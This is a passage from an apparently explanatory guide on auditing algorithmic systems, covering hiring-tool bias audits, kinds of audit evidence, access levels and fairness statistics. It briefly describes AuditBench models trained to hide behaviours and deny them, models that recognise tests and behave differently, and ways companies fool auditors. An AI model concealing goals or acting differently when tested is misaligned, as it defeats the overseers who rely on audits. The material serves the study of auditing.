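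Overall, men and women seemed to do about equally well. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which works out to an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) of 0.93. A common US benchmark treats anything below 0.8 as a warning. Several gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell looked at shortlisting separately and divided the records by salary, contract and age:

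| Shortlisting rates compared | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Women and men, €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Women and men, over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Women and men aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |
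| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.51% | 11.89% | 0.30 |

*Ratios as published, from unrounded rates.*

The gaps between sectors may be larger still. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlist, which implies that analysts shortlisted them at about 0.46 times the rate of men. In healthcare the bias ran the other way, and the same calculation implies that analysts shortlisted men at about 0.78 times the rate of women. The average minimum salary for women's matches was also €1,147 lower than for men's, and it was lower in 15 of 20 sectors.

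The figure for non-binary candidates looks the most alarming but is based on the least data. The 3.51% rate is ten out of 285 records, which may come from far fewer people. At the men's rate there would have been about 34, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a handful of different decisions would change the ratio a lot. The agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this is weak evidence because even at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, it would have forwarded only one or two.

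Other results also need care. People over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appear in the data. An exact zero looks more like a cut-off in registration or data cleaning than analysts' bias, and Galdón-Clavell considers both possible. The paper reports a ratio of 0.63 for candidates from outside the EU compared with Spaniards, but gives the group's size as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077%, which would mean that only a fifth of one record was forwarded. It also reports that 24% of records lack a gender, but counts more than 240,000 records each for men and women, which together would be nearly all the records.

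The audit could not establish why the gaps exist, because the data contained nothing on skills or experience. Analysts shortlisted graduates about 40% less often than people with only a high school education, and women were a majority in several graduate categories. Some of women's disadvantage could therefore come from employers or analysts avoiding people they considered overqualified. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' preferences as a cause of the full-time gap because analysts did the matching. But a chart in the same paper describes salaries for the "role applied to", so candidates' preferences may have played a part.

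The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the difference even if women's relative chances had stayed the same. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so women's relative chances did improve. Nobody documented a change to the software or a deliberate effort that would explain the improvement. The ratios in the table combine all five years, so they probably make the service look worse than it was in 2022, and they don't describe the service today.

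### What a narrower audit would have reported

Galdón-Clavell argues that a test of the tool's output alone would have compared the overall shares of men and women registered and hired, and passed the system. That comparison gave 0.93, which would have been a pass. An employer or regulator who read only that result would not have known about the gaps in better-paid and full-time work.

However, this comparison changes both how many stages the auditor examines and how finely the auditor divides the candidates. The hiring figures reflect choices by analysts and employers as well as TalentClue's search. To test TalentClue itself, an auditor would have to compare the profiles each search returned with those it left out, and nobody kept the second set. The figures therefore don't show whether the tool would have passed such a test, or whether one was possible.

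The gaps by salary, contract and age all appear at shortlisting, so an auditor who examined only that stage, but divided the records in the same way, would have found them. The wider scope was still useful because it showed that shortlisting was worth examining and that nobody could inspect the search. Comparing the records with the city's workforce revealed the missing age group. The near-equal hiring figures were weak evidence of fairness because the agency didn't systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist.

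### The case for a narrow scope

Narrow audits are cheaper, and their results are easier to compare and enforce. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", which checks a system against a public list of conditions, each specific enough to be clearly met or not. Two auditors with the same list should reach the same answer, and a regulator can act on a failure without first arguing about what fairness means. The company can run the tests itself and have the outside auditor verify the evidence, which saves work if it already has an internal team. Lam and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because their firm, BABL AI, performs such audits under New York City's hiring law, which covers only the automated tool.

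The Barcelona audit shows why a regulator might prefer this approach. It used five years of records, was published almost four years after the last of them, and could not establish whether candidates, software or analysts caused the gaps. A regulator would find it difficult to penalise anyone on that basis. A narrow audit of the wrong target does not help much either, because a company can pass it every year while the harm happens at another stage.

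*Auditing of AI* (2024) treats narrow and broad tests as complementary, because narrow tests are good at producing evidence of unlawful discrimination and broad ones can investigate where it comes from. A sensible plan is to map the whole system once and then repeat a few narrow tests where the map shows the most risk. In Barcelona, the agency could calculate shortlisting ratios by sex, salary band and contract type every year from data it already holds. O'Neil thinks a comprehensive audit of something as broad as ChatGPT is impossible. She suggests testing one pair of group and harm at a time, starting with the most serious. Her example is teenagers and disordered eating on social media.

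Auditors should publish what their audit left out. Galdón-Clavell explains that the funding restricted the audit to bias, and that she had identified possible privacy and governance risks but did not measure them. Without this explanation, readers could easily mistake the lack of privacy findings for evidence that the system had no privacy problems.

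## Getting access and evidence

Auditors can't answer some questions in an audit plan because nobody kept the evidence or the company won't share it. In Barcelona, for example, the auditor could not examine whom the search had left out because only the profiles it returned were on file. It is worth finding out early what evidence is available and what it could prove.

### Seven kinds of evidence

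Public outputs are the easiest evidence to get. Anyone can search Meta's Ad Library, a database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and a search can prove that a particular scam advertisement ran. Search results are much weaker evidence of how common scams are, because Meta controls what the library contains.

Scripted accounts, or "sock puppets", are useful for finding causes. An auditor can create two accounts that differ only in the user's stated sex and record which job advertisements each one receives. If the advertisements differ in the same way across many pairs, the platform is very probably responding to sex. But the accounts have invented histories, so the test doesn't show how often real women miss out on these advertisements.

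Auditors can use data donated by users to learn what people actually received from a platform. Volunteers install a browser extension that copies what they see, or download their own records and pass them on. However, volunteers are seldom typical and may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the platform.

A programming interface lets the auditor's software send thousands of inputs and collect the answers. The Gender Shades researchers measured error rates this way. The results describe the model behind the interface, but the product customers use may have different settings or extra filters. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which the data or models that companies shared did not match what users experienced.

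Decision records are the best evidence of unequal outcomes because they show what happened to real people. But they rarely show why, and they cover only the decisions the system made. Bommasani and colleagues could see from pymetrics's records that some applicants were rejected everywhere they applied. To simulate how applicants would have fared elsewhere, they also needed the models. In that simulation, every applicant got a recommendation from at least one model.

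Access to a model's internals includes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the values it computes while processing an input. An auditor can use these to search systematically for failures and test whether a safeguard survives further training. Weights and activations don't show how the model is used, such as which threshold a police force chose or how officers read the results. An auditor also can't work out a model's behaviour from its training data and methods alone, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

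Documents and staff interviews are the main source of evidence about what a company intended and knew. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when it ranked posts. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook's own data scientists found that posts provoking the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned this only from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider might have noticed the posts that provoked anger, but would have struggled to trace them to that weighting.

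For chatbots, an important document is the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives the model before a conversation starts. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial products and judged that about 40% of the products had at least one that worked against users, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. The instructions show what developers asked for, but not whether the models followed them. Some of the judgements are debatable. One instruction they judged harmful told the model never to discuss emotional topics or offer support, which its developer may have meant as caution.

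### Whether testing from outside is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out. A model accepts a practically endless variety of inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual phrase triggers.

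White-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, lets auditors rely less on guessing. They can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use that to construct inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Outside testers could try many conversations and find no flattery. They would have much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers if they could show that its internal state contains no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal. Access to internals also helps with repair, because auditors can test the model separately from the filters around it.

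The usual objection to giving auditors access is that they could leak trade secrets, or even the model itself. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on its premises, under the kind of confidentiality rules that bind financial auditors. They add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. The technical options are still immature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried hardware that protects both the model and the tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

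Cen and Alur reply that black-box access should be the minimum and that full access is often unnecessary. Black-box results come from the actual system, whereas a document may describe a system the company never built. Auditors can also run the same test on competing products and repeat it after a developer changes its model. Cen and Alur concede that such tests can't reveal intent or whether a developer followed good practice. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, mostly about how often deeper access justifies the burden and risk.

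Outsiders have found a lot without internal access. Gender Shades and the ACLU's test used only the access a customer has. But both looked for errors visible in the outputs, which are the easiest kind for a black-box test to find.

In a harder test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. Its best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool that generated many fragments of text for the model to continue. Tools that used the model's internals did worse than the black-box tool, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

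This is good evidence that access to a model's internals doesn't automatically improve an audit. It doesn't show that internals are useless, because the agent ran on a fairly small model and sometimes failed to use correct evidence that a tool had found. The best black-box tool also bypassed the normal chat format, which a customer using a chatbot can't do. An auditor can usually prove a gap in outcomes with only outside access, but should have more access before claiming that a dangerous failure is absent or that a company knew about one.

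### The AI Assurance Levels

An EU code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define a precise scale for it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies whose systems are at most a year behind the best. These levels describe the whole audit.

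| Level and confidence | Time | What auditors inspect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on and off; some documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals; samples of training data and logs; records of safety decisions; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
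| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals and training data; any decision or employee; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; sabotaged hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus the hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

*The four AI Assurance Levels.*

The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so a company could receive a damning report at AAL-4. At AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2 they rerun some of its internal tests, which can reveal that the company published only its best results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027,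 if investment began soon.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Most academics and newsrooms can't afford even AAL-1. The levels also combine the length of an audit with the depth of access, which don't always match, since an auditor might have access to a model's internals for only a week. Auditors of smaller systems can still adopt the scheme's best feature, listing what they took on trust.

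### When nobody recorded the group

To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which. In the pymetrics data, 59.83% of applicants had no recorded race and 51.97% had no recorded gender. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants for this information, and an employer that forbids the question, for whatever reason, makes its own hiring harder to audit. Bommasani and colleagues relied on what applicants reported about themselves and left out positions with fewer than 30 such reports. They could therefore test for adverse impact on Black applicants at only 772 of 1,746 positions, and it is unknown whether the other 974 are fair.

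Auditors often estimate race when they lack data on it, as in Meta's housing settlement. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, takes the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and multiplies each group's share by the proportion of that group's national population living in the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and the neighbourhood is home to two in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. The odds are 0.5 × 2 to 0.5 × 1, or two to one, so the applicant has a 67% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each race. The method is less reliable for telling Black from white Americans than for identifying Asian or Hispanic Americans, because Black and white Americans share many surnames.

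Even a fairly accurate method can reverse an audit's result. Imagine 500 Black and 500 white applicants, of whom an employer selects 36% and 50%. The impact ratio is 0.72, below the 0.8 benchmark. Now suppose the auditor doesn't know anyone's race and the method mislabels 100 people in each group:

| | Selected among those labelled Black | Selected among those labelled white | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
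| True groups | 180 of 500 (36.0%) | 250 of 500 (50.0%) | 0.72 |
| Errors unrelated to selection | 194 of 500 (38.8%) | 236 of 500 (47.2%) | 0.82 |
| Errors related to selection | 160 of 500 (32.0%) | 270 of 500 (54.0%) | 0.59 |

*An invented example with a 20% error rate in each group.*

In the second row the errors are random, so each labelled group mixes Black and white applicants. The two groups look more alike than they are, and the employer passes when it should have failed. In the third row the method mislabels Black applicants from mostly white neighbourhoods, 50% of whom the employer selects, and white applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods, 30% of whom it selects. These errors make the gap look larger than it is.

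If the errors are random, the auditor can correct for them. With equal groups and a 20% error rate, the measured gap is 60% of the true one, so dividing the measured 8.4 points by 0.6 gives the true gap of 14 points. The same correction in the third case would turn a gap of 22 points into nearly 37. The auditor should therefore ask a sample of applicants for their race, then check how often the method mislabels people and whether those people have unusual selection rates.

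New York City doesn't permit such estimates in the bias audits it requires of hiring tools. Cen and Alur explain that the audits instead leave applicants with no recorded race or sex out of the comparison. This avoids the errors in the table, but it can also bias the result if people who decline to answer fare differently from those who answer.

### When the company misleads the auditor

A company that knows what an auditor will check can improve only that. In 2024 Japanese regulators were judging Meta's efforts against scams by searching its Ad Library. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Internal documents said the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta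 says this was not misleading, because it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals probably did benefit users, but regulators could no longer use the searches to judge how many scams remained under other terms.

A company can sometimes pass a formal test by changing very few of its model's answers. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who submits 400 cases, 200 from each group, to a model whose gap in favourable decision rates is one percentage point over the limit. Each changed answer moves a group's rate by half a point, so the company can pass by changing two. In general, the number of answers it has to change is at least the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group.

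The auditor can plant cases whose true answers it already knows, for example from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* planted cases has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the auditor's chance of catching the company is 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*. With five planted cases and *q* at 0.8, the auditor would catch a company that changed two of 400 answers only about 2% of the time. To hide an excess gap of ten points, the company would have to change 20 answers, and the auditor would catch it 18% of the time with five planted cases and 87% of the time with 50.

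The auditor has to keep the planted cases secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a company that knows exactly how the auditor checks for honesty can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Checking against a well-known public dataset therefore gives the auditor little protection.

Godinot and colleagues propose also hiding which cases count. The company answers a much larger set of cases and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset using a cryptographic method that hides the selection from the company. In calculations on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. When the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, detection remained unlikely even with 50 planted cases. The calculations assume a number of changes that would be enough for the company to pass,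 but fewer might suffice, so the real benefit could be smaller. A company could still run a fairer model on the whole set, so the auditor needs some answers from ordinary use for comparison.

Model substitution is a known problem among companies that resell access to language models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might advertise one model but serve a smaller one from the same family, a modified version or a different model altogether. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 models from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with those typical of the advertised model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical exam when they used it directly and about 37% through the resellers. Such checks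 can't prove which model answered, and the study doesn't implicate official providers. But an auditor who used one of these resellers might have attributed another model's mistakes to Google's.

A provider that swaps models only occasionally is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the text of the answers and a copy of the advertised model. The test uses the copy to calculate how unlikely the model would be to give each answer, adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, it caught a provider that swapped one answer in ten at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never detected the swapping.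 Outsiders can't use the test on closed models because they don't have a copy.

Secure hardware could let users verify that they are dealing with the model that passed an audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs the audit inside protected hardware and publishes a signed result that users can check later. This would establish the model's identity but not the quality of the test, and it would not help with a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

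Auditors can use simpler checks to guard against a company that might show them only flattering documents or decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing random samples from logs, comparing public documents with private ones and protecting employees who report that something is missing. The auditor, not the company, should draw the sample and compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the employer's own total of applications. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

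### Legal risk and rights to data

Outside testers who lack a company's permission risk lawsuits and account bans. The US Supreme Court reduced the risk under the federal anti-hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people with permission to use a computer don't break that law merely by using it for an improper purpose. Companies can still sue over breaches of their terms or shut testers out. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers through a browser extension. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

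A safe harbour would protect testers who act in good faith and follow set rules. In 2024 researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue such testers or suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to adopt targeted safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices, while ensuring that someone is still liable for any harm. Much depends on who defines those practices, because rules written for professional firms could exclude the journalists and users who have found many of the known faults.

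The EU has gone further by giving researchers a right to data. Its Digital Services Act lets them request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, provided the research concerns "systemic risks" there, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requires the company to provide access. This route opened on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative.

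Companies have not always cooperated. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too burdensome for researchers to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data. The act also does not help researchers get decision records from a bank or a hiring vendor, which usually still requires the company's consent.

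## Measuring whether a system treats groups differently

An auditor who has decision records can begin by calculating each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that gets the favourable decision. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The US four-fifths rule sets a benchmark of 0.8 for this ratio.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so a low one may be bad luck. The usual check is a two-sample z-test, which divides the gap between the rates by the typical size of a chance gap:

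*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the groups had the same chance of selection, *z* would be more than 1.96 from zero only about 5% of the time, so auditors conventionally call a gap that large statistically significant. Adverse impact means that the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant.

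### How an average can hide a gap

Suppose an employer uses the same software to screen applicants for two jobs, and 200 Black and 200 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.75, against white applicants | 4.4 |
| Job B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60, against Black applicants | 4.1 |
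| Both jobs | 220 of 400 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.00 | 0 |

*An invented example.*

An auditor who combined the jobs would report equal selection rates. For job B alone, the selection rate across both groups is 160 of 400, or 0.4, and *z* is 0.20 / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.01), which is about 4.1. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Job A favors Black applicants, but this doesn't help those who applied for job B.

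Now suppose that only 20 people from each group applied for job B, and six Black and ten white applicants passed. The ratio is still 0.60, but *z* is about 1.3, so the gap is no longer significant. This isn't evidence that the software is fair. If its true pass rates were 30% and 50%, an audit with 20 applicants per group would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. To raise this probability, called the power of the test, to the common target of 80%, the auditor would need about 93 applicants per group.

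In very large samples, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 20,000 applicants per group, pass rates of 50% and 49% give a *z* of 2.0, although few people would worry about a ratio of 0.98. That is why the definition of adverse impact requires both a low ratio and a significant gap.

The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, as published by the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, treat 0.8 as a rough guide. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it matters in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual set of minority applicants. When numbers are small, auditors can add evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure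 elsewhere. (The agency has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.)

Groups get small quickly when auditors combine attributes, for example to look at Black women over 50. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how lopsided the decisions on a small group must be to count as evidence that the group is at a disadvantage. If a system rejects half of all applicants, it would have to reject at least nine out of a group of ten. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, even rejecting every member of a group counts as evidence only when the group has at least 35 members. Ferrara and colleagues suggest a test much like the one above when each group has at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people. For smaller groups, they use a Bayesian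 method that gives a range of plausible gaps. Reporting this range is more honest than listing a small group as "passed".

### What the pymetrics records showed

Bommasani and colleagues did these calculations on pymetrics's recommendations about real applicants. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so the vendor passes easily. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had reached the same conclusion.

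US guidelines judge adverse impact job by job, so the researchers then tested each position separately.

| Group | Average ratio across positions | Positions tested | With adverse impact, uncorrected | With adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.84 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 0.87 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
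| Hispanic | 0.92 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 0.96 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

*Adverse impact in pymetrics's recommendations, by position.*

The affected positions attracted many applicants, so about a tenth of positions account for a quarter of Black people's applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the rate of the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. Results differed much less by sex, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

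Even averages within one type of work usually hid adverse impact in individual positions. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, yet one position in six had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with an average below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, but those averages cover only eight and ten positions, respectively.

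Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave a trade magazine the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced, and said this was "roughly the pattern we found" (Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The table only partly supports her. Adverse impact against white applicants was rare, so the gaps didn't cancel out as they do in her hypothetical example. Black applicants were behind even on average, but their average ratio was above the permitted minimum of 0.8, while the ratios for many individual positions were below it.

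### Correcting for many tests

Someone who tests enough fair positions will find some that look unfair. At the usual 5% error rate, 772 tests of fair positions would produce about 39 false alarms. Also requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of them, but not those at positions with few applicants, where large gaps often arise by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions an auditor flags. For each position, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances. The auditor then ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one ranked *k* with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The auditor finds the highest-ranked p-value that is at or below its limit, and counts the gaps for that position and all those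 ranked before it as significant.

For example, suppose five positions have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the largest one within its limit, so the auditor flags the first three positions. With no correction, the auditor would flag four. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/5, would flag only one.

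The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 46 to six, so the evidence of a widespread problem there is weak. For Black applicants, 82 of 136 remained, which is far more than chance could explain. The evidence for each of the other 54 positions is too weak to be conclusive when so many are tested, but those positions may still be unfair. A regulator choosing where to investigate might reasonably use the uncorrected list, as the researchers acknowledge, because a false alarm would lead only to an inquiry.

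### When the same people fail everywhere

Pymetrics used 42 of its models to screen applicants for more than one employer, and even separate models reused the same person's game results for up to 330 days. An applicant mistakenly rejected by one employer therefore may not get an independent assessment from the next. To study this problem, Bommasani and colleagues measured how often applicants were rejected for every position they applied for, which they call systemic rejection.

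Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. On average, pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, so if four decisions were unrelated, roughly 3% of people would be rejected in all of them (0.418⁴). The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate of people rejected from every position was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. This group is small, at about 21 of 522 people, because 84% of applicants applied only once.

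For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what independent decisions by the companies would produce. The researchers conclude that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

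That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison only weakly supports it. The economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Some people would do badly with several employers even if each employer judged them independently. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, and they concede that this affects their finding on systemic rejection, but not their finding on adverse impact.

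They also simulated how 939 applicants would have fared with all 495 available models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. But people can't apply everywhere. When the simulated applicants tried only jobs connected to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

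Apart from the missing data on race, the main limit is that the findings cover one vendor, whose games may not resemble résumé screening. The researchers also don't know whom employers finally hired. They treat "not recommended" as a rejection, which is reasonable when positions average 2,404 applications, but some employers divided the scores into several tiers instead. They also couldn't check whether the models predicted good performance at work, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. Those questions matter in court, so the results justify investigating particular positions but don't prove that any employer broke the law.

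### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates ignore whether the decisions were correct. If auditors later learn what happened, they can compare mistakes as well. For a tool that labels defendants as high-risk if it predicts they will reoffend, the main measures are:

- **Base rate:** the share of a group that reoffends.
- **False positive rate:** among people who don't reoffend, the share the tool labels high-risk.
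- **False negative rate:** among people who do reoffend, the share it labels low-risk.
- **Positive predictive value:** among people it labels high-risk, the share who reoffend.
- **Calibration:** whether a given score means the same probability of reoffending in every group.

The dispute over Northpointe's risk scores was about which of these measures to use. ProPublica relied on the false positive rate, which was nearly twice as high for Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why both were right about the data. Among 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all these measures.

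In a hypothetical example, 50% of the people in one group of 1,000 will reoffend, compared with 30% in another group of the same size. The tool identifies 60% of the people who will reoffend in each group.

| | Group A | Group B, if labels are equally reliable | Group B, if error rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 300 | 180 | 180 |
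| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% | 56% |

*An invented example of the conflict between fairness measures.*

In the middle column, a high-risk label is right 75% of the time in both groups, but harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely to get one as harmless people in group B. In the last column, the tool wrongly labels another 80 people in group B, which removes that difference but makes the label much less reliable there. Selection rates differ in both cases, because the tool labels 400 people in group A but only 240 in group B in the middle column and 320 in the last.

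Chouldechova shows that this follows from an equation that holds for any such tool. If *p* is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the two error rates and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPRs) must differ. When PPV and FNR are equal, the FPR is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. In Broward County, this ratio was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, so equal PPVs and FNRs would have given Black defendants an FPR about 1.6 times as high. The actual gap was larger because the tool also had a lower FNR for Black defendants.

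*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of people who reoffend and *y* that of people who don't. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number who reoffend, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). If one group's base rate is 50% and the other's is 30%, *y* must equal both 1 − *x* and about 0.43 × (1 − *x*). This is possible only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. The paper also shows that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect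 prediction.

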